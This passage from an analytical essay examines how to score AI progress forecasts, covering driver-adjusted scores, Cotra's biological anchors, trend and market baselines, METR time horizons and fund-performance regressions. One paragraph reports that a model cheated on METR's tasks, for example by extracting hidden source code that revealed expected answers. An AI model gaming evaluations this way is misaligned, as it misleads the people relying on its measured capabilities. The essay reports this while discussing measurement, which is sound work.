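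The correction made five of the seven inconsistent projections consistent, but it made one consistent projection, from 1970, inconsistent. The average skill score across all 17 projections was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Like C in the example, several models from the 1970s were right partly because their mistakes cancelled. They assumed that the atmosphere responds to forcing immediately, which made them too sensitive, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. Anyone who used driver-adjusted scores only to excuse failed forecasts would miss forecasts that succeeded partly because their errors cancelled.

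The method also fails when the assumed world is too different from the real one. Hansen's Scenario C assumed drastic cuts in emissions, with roughly constant forcing after 2000. Its skill score fell from 0.66 to 0.28 after the correction, although it came from the same climate model as Scenario B. The correction assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which isn't true when forcing has levelled off and warming is still catching up. Correcting AI forecasts could run into the same problem if data centres take years to affect the systems that people measure.

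### Asking for conditional forecasts in advance

Hansen's three scenarios were conditional forecasts, each describing the warming to expect if emissions followed a certain path. An organiser can ask AI forecasters for similar forecasts, such as the best score on a benchmark by a set date if the largest training run uses less than ten times today's compute, between ten and a hundred times, or more than a hundred times. On that date, the organiser scores the forecast for the condition that held and voids the others.

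This avoids the forecaster's dilemma because the organiser chooses the condition beforehand, and the condition concerns the driver, not the event. Under a proper score, forecasters still do best by reporting their true probability of the event given that the condition holds. If the organiser scored answers only when the event happened, forecasters would do best by always answering 100%.

Forecasters should also give the probability of each condition. Suppose compute grows a hundredfold and the score rises by at least 35 points, and the two forecasters had said:

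| | Chance of hundredfold growth | Chance of the 35-point rise if compute grows a hundredfold | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Forecaster B | 80% | 20% | 16% |

Both forecasters gave the actual combination a 16% chance, for a logarithmic score of 1.83. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, A's score splits into 1.61 for the driver and 0.22 for the link, and B's into 0.22 for the driver and 1.61 for the link. This split doesn't require guessing what either forecaster would have said if they had known how much compute would grow.

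A forecast whose condition fails is untested and shouldn't count as a miss. Scenario C projected less warming than occurred, but it was not a prediction that emissions would fall. However, voiding such forecasts gives forecasters little reason to think hard about conditions they consider unlikely. If someone gives a condition a 5% chance, an answer 20 points away from what they believe worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.002.

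The other drawback is that one period usually tests only one condition. If compute grows a hundredfold, a forecaster who expects high scores regardless of compute will look as good as one who expects them only if compute grows. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing conditions that may hold for some developers and fail for others, such as whether a company's next model uses ten times the compute of its last. Several conditions could then come true in the same year.

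### Biological anchors and the actual figures

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known AI forecast that states its assumptions about what drives AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would transform the economy. Her estimates used comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then forecast when training it would become affordable, given the price of hardware, companies' willingness to spend and improvements in algorithms. Her model gave a 46% chance that this would happen by 2050.

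Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Ajeya Cotra's assumptions with forecasts by the XPT's superforecasters. The table's figures for what actually happened are later estimates by Epoch AI.

| Driver | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Estimate of the actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | about $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
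| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | about 8 months |

Cotra's forecast of spending was much closer than the superforecasters'. If GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the most expensive run, her forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was 2.5 times too high and theirs was about 11 times too low. Their forecast was for a year earlier than hers, but Epoch AI's estimates of spending had already passed it by 2023. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* had earlier judged that Cotra's figure seemed too high, and Cotra herself thought it less likely in 2022 than she had in 2020.

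Algorithms improved much faster than either Cotra or the superforecasters expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) puts the actual improvement at 200% a year, while Cotra assumed 30%. Over five years, the actual rate compounds to a 243-fold gain and Cotra's to a fourfold gain. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and her estimate relied mostly on one study of image recognition. The superforecasters expected faster improvement than she did, but their question was only about image recognition, where progress may be easier. They therefore did not predict slower progress than Cotra on both of these drivers, as a single directional bias would imply.

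The analyst would next put the actual figures into the model. The *Takeoff speeds update* did this in 2025 for a successor model by Tom Davidson, which originally forecast that AI would be able to automate the whole economy by about 2040. Davidson's model had assumed that effective compute, which combines physical compute with better algorithms, would grow about 2.5-fold a year, but it actually grew about 12-fold a year. Correcting this moved the date to late 2034. The update reached about 2030 only by also raising the estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate, and that change is a judgement about AI rather than a correction to a driver.

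Nobody can score these recalculated dates yet, because none has arrived. The record so far tests Cotra's forecasts of the drivers, but not her estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this estimate was the hard part and that she got it seriously wrong. It also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo praised the model but replaced her estimate with his own. In terms of the earlier example, Cotra did well on one driver and badly on another, and nobody can yet calculate her link error.

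Correcting for algorithmic progress is also partly circular. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, researchers measure this progress by how much less compute a system needs to reach a given capability. If capability rises faster than physical compute can explain, measured algorithmic progress rises too. A forecaster who underestimated what a given amount of compute would achieve could then appear to have understood how inputs translate into capability and misjudged only how fast algorithms would improve. Physical compute and spending are safer to correct for because analysts can measure them without test scores.

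The estimates of algorithmic progress also disagree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that imply roughly a three- to fourfold gain each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability will fall about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. With a range that wide, an analyst could make many different forecasts look right.

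The starting point is uncertain as well. Cotra estimated that artificial systems were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If so, the estimate isn't specific to the algorithms of 2020, so it is unclear how much progress since 2020 an analyst should add to it.

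Recalculation also assumes that the forecaster would have kept the other inputs the same. A modeller who had known how fast algorithms would improve might have raised the estimate of the compute required, to keep the final date at a plausible-sounding 2050. The recalculated forecast would then be one the modeller would not have made. Conditional forecasts avoid this problem because forecasters give their answer for each condition in advance.

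Putting one group's assumptions into the other's model can still show where the two disagree before any outcome is known. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median forecasts into Cotra's model, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the difference came from spending and hardware prices. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every 2.5 years after 2025, while the superforecasters' figures implied a doubling every 8.4 years.

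But the superforecasters also disagreed with the model itself. With their own inputs, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but in a survey they put the chance at 3.75%. They therefore had low expectations for AI for at least two reasons. They expected the drivers to grow more slowly, and they doubted that the drivers would lead to transformative AI. Only their forecast of slower growth has been tested much.

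The same two sources could explain why the superforecasters gave such low probabilities to the results on MATH and MMLU. To find out, an analyst would need to know how many points each of them thought a tenfold increase in spending would add.

### When progress attracts the investment

The main objection to driver-adjusted scoring is that investment responds to progress. If early results persuade companies to spend more, a forecaster who expected impressive results could foresee the spending as well. Replacing everyone's spending forecasts with the actual figure would take away that forecaster's advantage.

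Cotra's forecast of how fast spending would grow after 2025 relied on this kind of reasoning. Hadshar reports that Cotra assumed companies would have an incentive to build a transformative model, then estimated how much they would be willing to spend on one. Many XPT forecasters instead estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* treats the incentive Cotra assumed as an upper bound. If spending does grow as fast as she expected, replacing both her forecast and the XPT forecasters' with the actual figure would remove an advantage that came from her view of what AI would be worth to companies.

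Other work on AI forecasting also treats investment as partly a result of progress. The *Takeoff speeds update* says that useful AI systems could attract funding that speeds up later progress. In his review of GATE, a model of AI and the economy, Ryan Greenblatt praised how it models AI revenue paying for more chip factories. A comment on *Timelines to Transformative AI* suggested that investment would depend on how people perceived the next jump in capabilities. If revenue pays for later training runs, the AI Digest respondents, who underestimated AI revenue in 2025, may also have misjudged a driver of future AI progress.

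The feedback can also distort the link. Suppose that better algorithms add 10 points to the benchmark in the earlier example, that investors respond by paying for a hundredfold increase in compute, and that each tenfold increase adds 15 points. The total rise is still 40 points. A's rule of 20 points per tenfold increase seems to fit perfectly, but only because A overestimated the effect of compute by 10 points and missed the 10 points from algorithms. A would therefore be likely to mispredict what would happen if a government limited compute. Climate projections mostly avoid this problem, since a warmer year does little to change emissions over the next few decades.

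Given this objection, the analyst should report both the raw and adjusted scores, and score the forecasts of the drivers separately, so that B gets credit for foreseeing the growth in compute and A gets credit for understanding its effect. Correcting only for changes that had little to do with AI progress, such as a pandemic that disrupts chip supplies, also helps. Where AI progress attracted investment, the forecaster's expectation of that investment is part of the forecast.

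Separating the driver from the link is still useful because spending can't grow at the recent rate for long. The *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that physical compute can keep growing at its current rate only until about 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of systems. A group that did well in the early 2020s because it foresaw the rise in spending would also need to foresee the slowdown, and its earlier scores can't show whether it will.

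## Simple extrapolation as the standard to beat

A forecaster can predict rising spending or benchmark scores just by extending the recent trend. A mechanical forecast like this is called a baseline. The two most common baselines are "no change", which repeats the latest value, and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent rate of growth. Neither requires any judgment about AI, so a baseline can serve as a null model. A group that only matches the trend may well have been right when others were wrong, but it has not shown any knowledge beyond what was in the recent figures.

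### Skill scores

A skill score expresses a group's accuracy relative to a baseline. For scores on which lower is better, such as the Brier score, the formula is

$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{group's score}}{\text{baseline's score}}$$

A perfect forecaster gets 1, a forecaster who does as well as the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the invented fast world, eight of ten "faster" events happened. Group F gave all of them 70%, group S gave them 30%, and group D could pick out the easiest and hardest but had no lean relative to the midpoint. Here are their skill scores against three baselines:

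| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Group F | Group S | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (0% on everything) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 50% on everything | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.64 | 0.38 |
| Steep trend (80% on everything) | 0.16 | −0.06 | −1.56 | 0.04 |

Even group S looks skilful when compared with "no change", though it expected slow progress and couldn't tell which events would happen. Group D could tell, but it looks ordinary when compared with the steep trend. If progress had been slow, "no change" would have scored 0.20, and group F's skill against it would have been −1.05 instead of 0.79.

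Each row divides all the groups' scores by the same number, so the order of the groups is the same in every row. A baseline can therefore show whether the better group did anything that a simple rule would not have done, but not which group forecast better.

### Departures from the baseline

An analyst can also check whether a group was right to depart from the baseline where it did. With *f* as the forecast, *b* as the baseline and *y* as the outcome, the regression is

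$$y_i - b_i = \alpha + \beta\,(f_i - b_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

If β is 1, outcomes rose above or fell below the baseline by as much as the group expected, apart from any error common to all the questions. If β is 0, the group's departures from the baseline carried no information. If β is between 0 and 1, the departures were in the right direction but too large, and if it is above 1, they were too small.

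The constant, α, matters most for telling lean from discrimination. It absorbs any amount by which outcomes exceed the baseline on every question, including the effect of a common shock. Suppose a group adds ten points to the trend on every question. Its departures from the trend are all equal, so the analyst can't estimate β, and the group has shown only a lean. If the analyst leaves α out, the same group's lean looks like skill, because β comes out positive whenever progress outpaces the trend.

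The four percentage-scored benchmarks in the AI Digest survey allow a small test, with each benchmark's starting score as the baseline. The estimate of β is 2.0, so when the median predicted rise was ten points larger for one benchmark than for another, the actual rise tended to be about 20 points larger. This is encouraging but not significant at the 5% level, because the estimate is 3.4 standard errors from zero and a test with only four points requires 4.3. A baseline of no change also gives forecasters credit for anything they learned by extending each benchmark's own trend.

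### The XPT and its two algorithms

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT's participants with two kinds of baseline, "no change" and trend extrapolation, on the 38 settled questions. Individual forecasters did not beat either kind. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change", and it did not outperform trend extrapolation.

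Noise may account for part of the gap between individual forecasts and the median, since taking the median removes much of that noise. Many participants may therefore have had about as much information as the trend line provides but reflected it less consistently in their forecasts.

The many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities also favoured the algorithms. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, a careful forecaster who gave it a 3% chance scores slightly worse than a rule that gave it zero. A forecast that no carbon would be captured from the air would have missed by 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast missed by 0.31 million.

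AI was different, since a forecast of "no change" was badly wrong on all four measures of AI progress. The overall result therefore can't show whether participants, or the experts who expected more AI progress than the superforecasters did, were more accurate on those questions than a simple extrapolation of the trend.

The XPT result has a well-known precedent in Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which compared experts' forecasts about politics and economics with those of crude rules, including some that extended the recent rate of change. The experts failed to beat the extrapolation rules, and formal statistical models did better than both.

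### Where the line starts and how it bends

For a benchmark such as MATH, extending the trend could produce many different forecasts. The best score was 6.9% in August 2021 and still about 7% on 29 June 2022, so extending the trend that day would have given a forecast of about 7% for June 2023. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% the next day. A straight line from mid-August 2021 to that score reaches about 100% by June 2023.

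A logistic curve is S-shaped and flattens as it approaches 100%, so it suits percentages better. Fitting one to two scores means multiplying the odds of a correct answer by the same factor each month, which gives about 95% for June 2023. The actual result was 69.6%, so both trends were far too high. Repeating Minerva's score would have been 19 points too low, a smaller error than either trend made.

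With the 2023 result in hand, an analyst could have extended the lines again:

| Fitted from | Straight line, June 2024 | Logistic, June 2024 | Straight line, June 2025 | Logistic, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to June 2023 | 103% | 93% | 136% | 99% |
| June 2022 to June 2023 | 89% | 84% | 108% | 92% |

Three of the four straight-line forecasts are impossible. For 2024, moving the starting point by less than a year changes the forecasts by 10 to 14 points, more than switching between the two shapes does. A forecast of 88% would be too optimistic by one of these baselines and too pessimistic by another.

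METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete with a given reliability, have no ceiling at 100%, so extrapolating them raises a different problem, which is choosing the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that for models released from 2019 to March 2025, a constant doubling time fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity by a fixed date. METR also rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks like constant doubling, so tiny differences in the data would imply very different ceilings.

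The horizon series also shows how much a forecast depends on its starting date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Extrapolating from GPT-4 and GPT-5 to February 2026 gives 3.6 hours with a straight line and 6.6 hours with a constant doubling time. Starting from o1 instead of GPT-4 gives 4.8 and 9.3 hours. All four forecasts are below the 12-hour estimate, but METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The result therefore counts against the straight lines, which fall below the interval, but can't show which doubling rate is better, because both of those forecasts fall within it.

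### How well extrapolation has worked

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) tested extrapolating scores from training compute instead of time. Across a tenfold increase in compute, the forecasts missed the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, by an average of 6 percentage points, and scores on individual tasks by an average of 18. A trend is therefore harder to beat on a broad average than on a single test. Errors like these also show how wide the baseline's range should be, which matters when comparing it with forecasters who give percentiles. Anyone using Owen's method to forecast a date must also forecast compute, so a miss could come from the compute forecast or from the assumed relationship between compute and score.

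In 2025, *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before, did worse than a plain curve. A reader pointed out in *tdko's Shortform*, a 2025 discussion thread, that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. In December, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On that comparison, the curve was about nine times too high. But by May 2026, METR had listed a model at just over three hours on a revised set of tasks, so the error looks much smaller when measured in months of delay than in hours of horizon.

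Progress then exceeded the simple trend. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's 50% horizon for the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

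Cotra's forecast was modestly higher than a stated baseline, and early evidence suggests that she was right to go higher. However, METR warns that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The extrapolated trend and her median were both above that limit, so the suite couldn't have shown which was closer.

### The horizon forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave median forecasts of 3.4 hours (experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters) for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours on 20 April. Those medians can look sensible or timid, depending on which trend they are compared with. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) estimated that 50% horizons had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019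 was about seven months, though press accounts of METR's chart often give four months. METR says that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the table applies these rates to the 80% horizon. The last column starts again from 8 May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

| Doubling time | End of 2026, from 1.5 hours on 20 April | End of 2026, from 3.1 hours on 8 May |
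|---|---|---|
| 7 months (since 2019) | 3.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 5.8 hours | 10.9 hours |
| 4 months (press accounts) | 6.4 hours | 12.0 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 10.9 hours | 19.6 hours |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians were within a few minutes of the seven-month trend, the slowest of these rates, and well below the others. Whether or not the forecasters used that trend, their medians added almost nothing to it.

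Starting the trends 18 days later nearly doubles every forecast. Mythos Preview's result was far above the roughly 1.7 hours that even the fastest trend implied for 8 May. The record for the best model rises in jumps, so a trend that starts just before a jump gives lower forecasts than one that starts just after it.

The panel's longer-run forecasts departed much further from the trend. At one doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would go from 1.5 hours to eight in about 17 months, by September 2027. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Together with their forecast for 2026, the experts' date implies that each doubling after this year will take more than two years. The experts are clearly predicting a slowdown, so the outcome will be a better test of their judgment than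 the outcome of a forecast that nearly matches an old trend.

### An uncertain outcome

The outcome for 2026 may be hard to establish. In August, Mythos Preview was still the latest model in METR's list of updates, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Naam puts the same model at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The experts' and superforecasters' medians both fall between these two figures.

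METR also says its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and three recent models, including GPT-5.5, had no estimate. In June, METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup.

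On 20 November, METR published an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

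New tasks could change the measured horizon even if AI had not improved. In the January revision, the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring. But the November tasks differ more in kind, so the organisers of a forecasting contest need to specify which task suite counts and how they will treat runs in which the model cheats.

Filling the gap with another extrapolation would be a mistake. Naam describes Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal capability index, that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Using such an estimate as the outcome would unfairly favor trend-based forecasts, because the estimate itself assumes that an earlier relationship has continued.

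Naam mainly objects that the benchmark trend doesn't describe real work. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR says most jobs are messier. A forecaster could therefore match the chart exactly and still be wrong about how much research AI can do.

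### Copying the market price

Questions about elections or wars often have no trend to extrapolate, but there may be a prediction market for them, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract is roughly the market's probability for the event. A forecaster who just copies this price adds no information.

ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with one another and with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and participants see the price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market. By 11 August, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

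However, this test set a higher standard than copying the price participants saw, because it used the price on the due date, which reflected ten more days of news. The due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the displayed price. The extra news alone gives it a skill score of 0.09 relative to the displayed price. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the displayed price.

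An AI system called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters came closest to beating the newer price. On 57 settled market questions, the superforecaster median had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, for a skill score of 0.17. Cassi and the superforecaster median each pass an ordinary significance test when tested alone. Dominus thinks it is fair to test these two without the correction for multiple comparisons because other people had singled them out weeks before his analysis. Anyone who searched all 527 forecasters for the best results and then tested only those would find some apparent winners by luck.

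ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it lowered their score on average. A leaderboard that showed only the 68.1 would credit the models for the traders' forecasts.

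As in the XPT, many questions left little room for judgment. Half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, so a different mix of questions could change how hard the baseline is to beat.

A market price also includes any bias the traders share. If they consistently underestimate AI progress, a group that doesn't know which events will happen can still add ten points to every AI price and beat a forecaster who copies the prices unchanged. The regression on departures from the baseline is as useful here as with a trend, if it includes the constant.

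### Fixing the baseline in advance

An analyst who chooses the baseline after learning the outcome can reach nearly any verdict. By the time the LEAP survey closed on 11 May, METR's published figures could justify end-of-2026 baselines ranging from 1.5 hours ("no change") to almost 20 hours. If the year ended at eight hours, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would be closer than "no change" or the steepest trend, but further away than the four-month trend from either starting date. Critics and defenders of the experts could each pick a reasonable-looking baseline that supported their view.

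Organisers can prevent this by publishing the baseline forecast with the questions. They need to state the data, the starting date and the shape of the curve, and give a range based on how far similar extrapolations have missed. If two trends seem equally defensible, organisers can publish both, and a group that beats only the less accurate one has a weaker claim to skill.

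## What fund performance evaluation teaches about lean and skill

Investors also judge fund managers against a baseline, usually the return of the whole stock market. That comparison can mislead them, because a fund full of risky shares tends to beat the market in a boom and trail it in a slump, even if its manager chose the shares at random. Economists have been trying to separate risk from skill since the 1960s, with far more data than anyone has on AI forecasts.

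### Alpha and beta

Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, compared each fund's yearly returns with the market's, using the regression

$$R_{jt} - R_{Ft} = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,(R_{Mt} - R_{Ft}) + u_{jt}$$

Here *R<sub>jt</sub>* is the return of fund *j* in year *t*, *R<sub>Mt</sub>* is the market's return, *R<sub>Ft</sub>* is the return on a safe government bond, and *u<sub>jt</sub>* is random error. Beta measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. A fund with a beta of 1.5 should beat the bond by 30 percentage points when the market beats it by 20, and trail the bond by 30 points when the market trails it by 20.

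Alpha is the average return left after allowing for beta. Someone who buys shares at random and holds them should expect an alpha of zero, whatever their beta. Jensen therefore treated a positive alpha as a sign that the manager could forecast share prices.

He studied 115 funds, with 10 to 20 yearly returns for each. Their average beta was 0.84, so they took less risk than the market, and comparing raw returns would have been unfair to them. Even after adjusting for risk, they earned about 1.1% a year less than expected, after expenses. Only three had an alpha significantly above zero at the 5% level, when luck alone would have produced five or six.

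### More than one factor

Factors other than the market also move many shares together. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser calculated that investors could have earned a risk-adjusted excess return of 10% a year by investing in recent winners, or funds with "hot hands". Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, looked for the source of such gains in the records of 1,892 funds from 1962 to 1993. Each January he sorted the funds into ten groups by the previous year's return, then tracked each group for a year. The top group went on to beat the bottom group by about 8% a year.

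The top and bottom groups had almost the same market beta, so Jensen's regression explained none of this gap. It gave the previous year's winners an alpha of about 2.6% a year, which looks like skill. Carhart then added three more factors:

$$r_t = \alpha + b\,\text{Market}_t + s\,\text{Size}_t + h\,\text{Value}_t + p\,\text{Momentum}_t + e_t$$

The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French had already proposed the size and value factors. Size is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones. Value is the return on companies that are cheap relative to the book value of their assets minus the return on expensive ones. Carhart added momentum, which is the return on shares that rose most over the past year minus the return on those that did worst.

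Size, value and momentum accounted for 4.6 of the 8 percentage points. Differences in fund expenses accounted for another 0.7 and trading costs for about 1. Most of the rest came from unusually bad results in the bottom group. The gap between the top group and the second-worst group was 5.4 points, and factors other than skill explained all but 0.1 points of it.

Most of the winning funds had not followed a momentum strategy. Carhart concluded that they happened to own shares that had risen, and such shares tend to keep rising for a while. More than 80% of the funds in the top group dropped out of it the following year.

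An analyst of AI forecasts who adjusts only for a general lean could mistake fixed leans for skill, as could a fund analyst who adjusts only for the market. On Metaculus, for example, a forecaster who always expected higher benchmark scores and slower growth in computing than the crowd did could have beaten it on both without leaning either way overall. The analyst would need a separate factor for each subject to see that two fixed leans could explain the result.

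### The same regression for forecasters

For two groups of AI forecasters, the regression becomes

$$D_t = \alpha + \beta\,S_t + e_t$$

*D<sub>t</sub>* is the first group's average lead in Brier score in period *t*, and *S<sub>t</sub>*, the surprise, is how much faster AI progressed than some reference forecast. Beta is the first group's lean relative to the second. Alpha is the part of the first group's lead that does not depend on the speed of progress.

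If each group gives one probability to every oriented question, beta has an exact value. With *p* and *q* as the groups' probabilities and *o* as the share of events that happen, the earlier formula for the lead on one question averages to

$$D = 2(p - q)\left(o - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)$$

If the surprise is measured from the midpoint between the two forecasts, it is the term in the large brackets, beta is 2(*p* − *q*) and alpha is zero. With group F at 70% and group S at 30%, beta is 0.8. In the invented fast world, where 80% of events happen, the surprise is 0.3. F's lead is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which is the whole gap between their scores.

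The next table compares three of the invented groups with a constant 50% forecast. The surprise is the outcome rate minus 0.5, so it is +0.3 in the fast world and −0.3 in the slow one.

| Group | Lead in fast world | Lead in slow world | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: 70% on everything | 0.080 | −0.160 | −0.040 | 0.40 |
| D: sorts the extremes, no lean | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0 |
| D's sorting with 70% on the middle six | 0.192 | −0.048 | 0.072 | 0.40 |

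Group D's ability to sort the questions shows up entirely in its alpha. Adding a lean doubles the group's lead in the fast world. But if the two worlds are equally likely, it also lowers the group's alpha, because a lean loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right.

### Why the second period has to be slower

Estimating these alphas and betas required results from both worlds. Suppose an analyst has results from only one period, in which progress was two standard deviations faster than the reference forecast and one group led by 0.10. Many combinations of alpha and beta fit that result exactly. The last column shows what each combination implies for a later period in which progress is one standard deviation slower than the reference.

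| Alpha | Beta | Lead when the surprise is +2 | Lead when the surprise is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| −0.05 | 0.075 | 0.10 | −0.125 |

The group in the top row has skill and no lean. The group in the third row has only a lean, and the group in the bottom row is worse than its rival except when progress is fast. After one period of fast progress, all four groups have the same record.

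If the group then leads by 0.04 in the slower period, the line through the two results gives a beta of 0.02 and an alpha of 0.06. But luck also affects each lead. If it has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each period, the estimate of alpha has a standard deviation of 0.037, so an alpha of 0.06 could easily be chance.

A second fast period would help much less. If the surprises were +2 and +1.5, the standard deviation of the estimated alpha would be 0.25, nearly seven times as large, because the analyst would have to extend a line through two nearby points back to a surprise of zero.

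*Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* reproduced Carhart's results for 1963 to 1993 but found no significant persistence in fund returns from 1994 to 2018. One reason was that the styles that had favoured past winners earned lower returns in the later period. Investors who expected three decades of persistence to continue would have been disappointed.

A lean can also produce gains for some time before it stops. Ehsani and Linnainmaa (2019), in *Factor Momentum and the Momentum Factor*, found that the average factor earned 0.53% a month after a year of gains, but only 0.01% a month after a year of losses. If fast years of AI progress also tend to follow one another, a group with a fixed lean could win several contests in a row.

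### Knowing when to lean

A fund manager who expects the market to rise can move money from bonds into shares, then move it back before a fall. Economists call this market timing. It differs from a fixed preference for risk and doesn't require skill at picking individual shares.

Jensen described timing as a beta that varies around a target level. If the manager can foresee the market to some extent, beta will tend to be higher when the market does unexpectedly well. In the forecasting version, a group's beta in period *t* is β + *aS<sub>t</sub>*, where *a* is above zero if the group tends to lean in the right direction. Putting this into the regression gives

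$$D_t = \alpha + \beta\,S_t + a\,S_t^2 + e_t$$

Jack Treynor and Kay Mazuy based their 1966 timing test on the squared term. A successful timer gains from large surprises in both directions, so its results curve upwards at both ends. Roy Henriksson and Robert Merton later proposed a test that fits one beta to rising markets and another to falling ones. A successful timer should have a higher beta when the market rises.

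Here are three invented groups over four periods:

| Surprise in the speed of AI | Fixed lean (β = 0.05) | Skill at single questions (α = 0.075) | Timing (*a* = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.10 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
| −1 | −0.05 | 0.075 | 0.03 |
| +1 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.03 |
| +2 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Without the squared term, the regression gives the timer an alpha of 0.075 and a beta of zero, the same as the group that is good at single questions. Jensen knew that his alpha would include successful timing, and he accepted this because he wanted to detect forecasting ability of any kind. The difference between the two skills matters more to someone choosing between AI forecasters, because the timer can predict whether AI progress will be fast over the next two years but may have no idea which benchmark will rise most.

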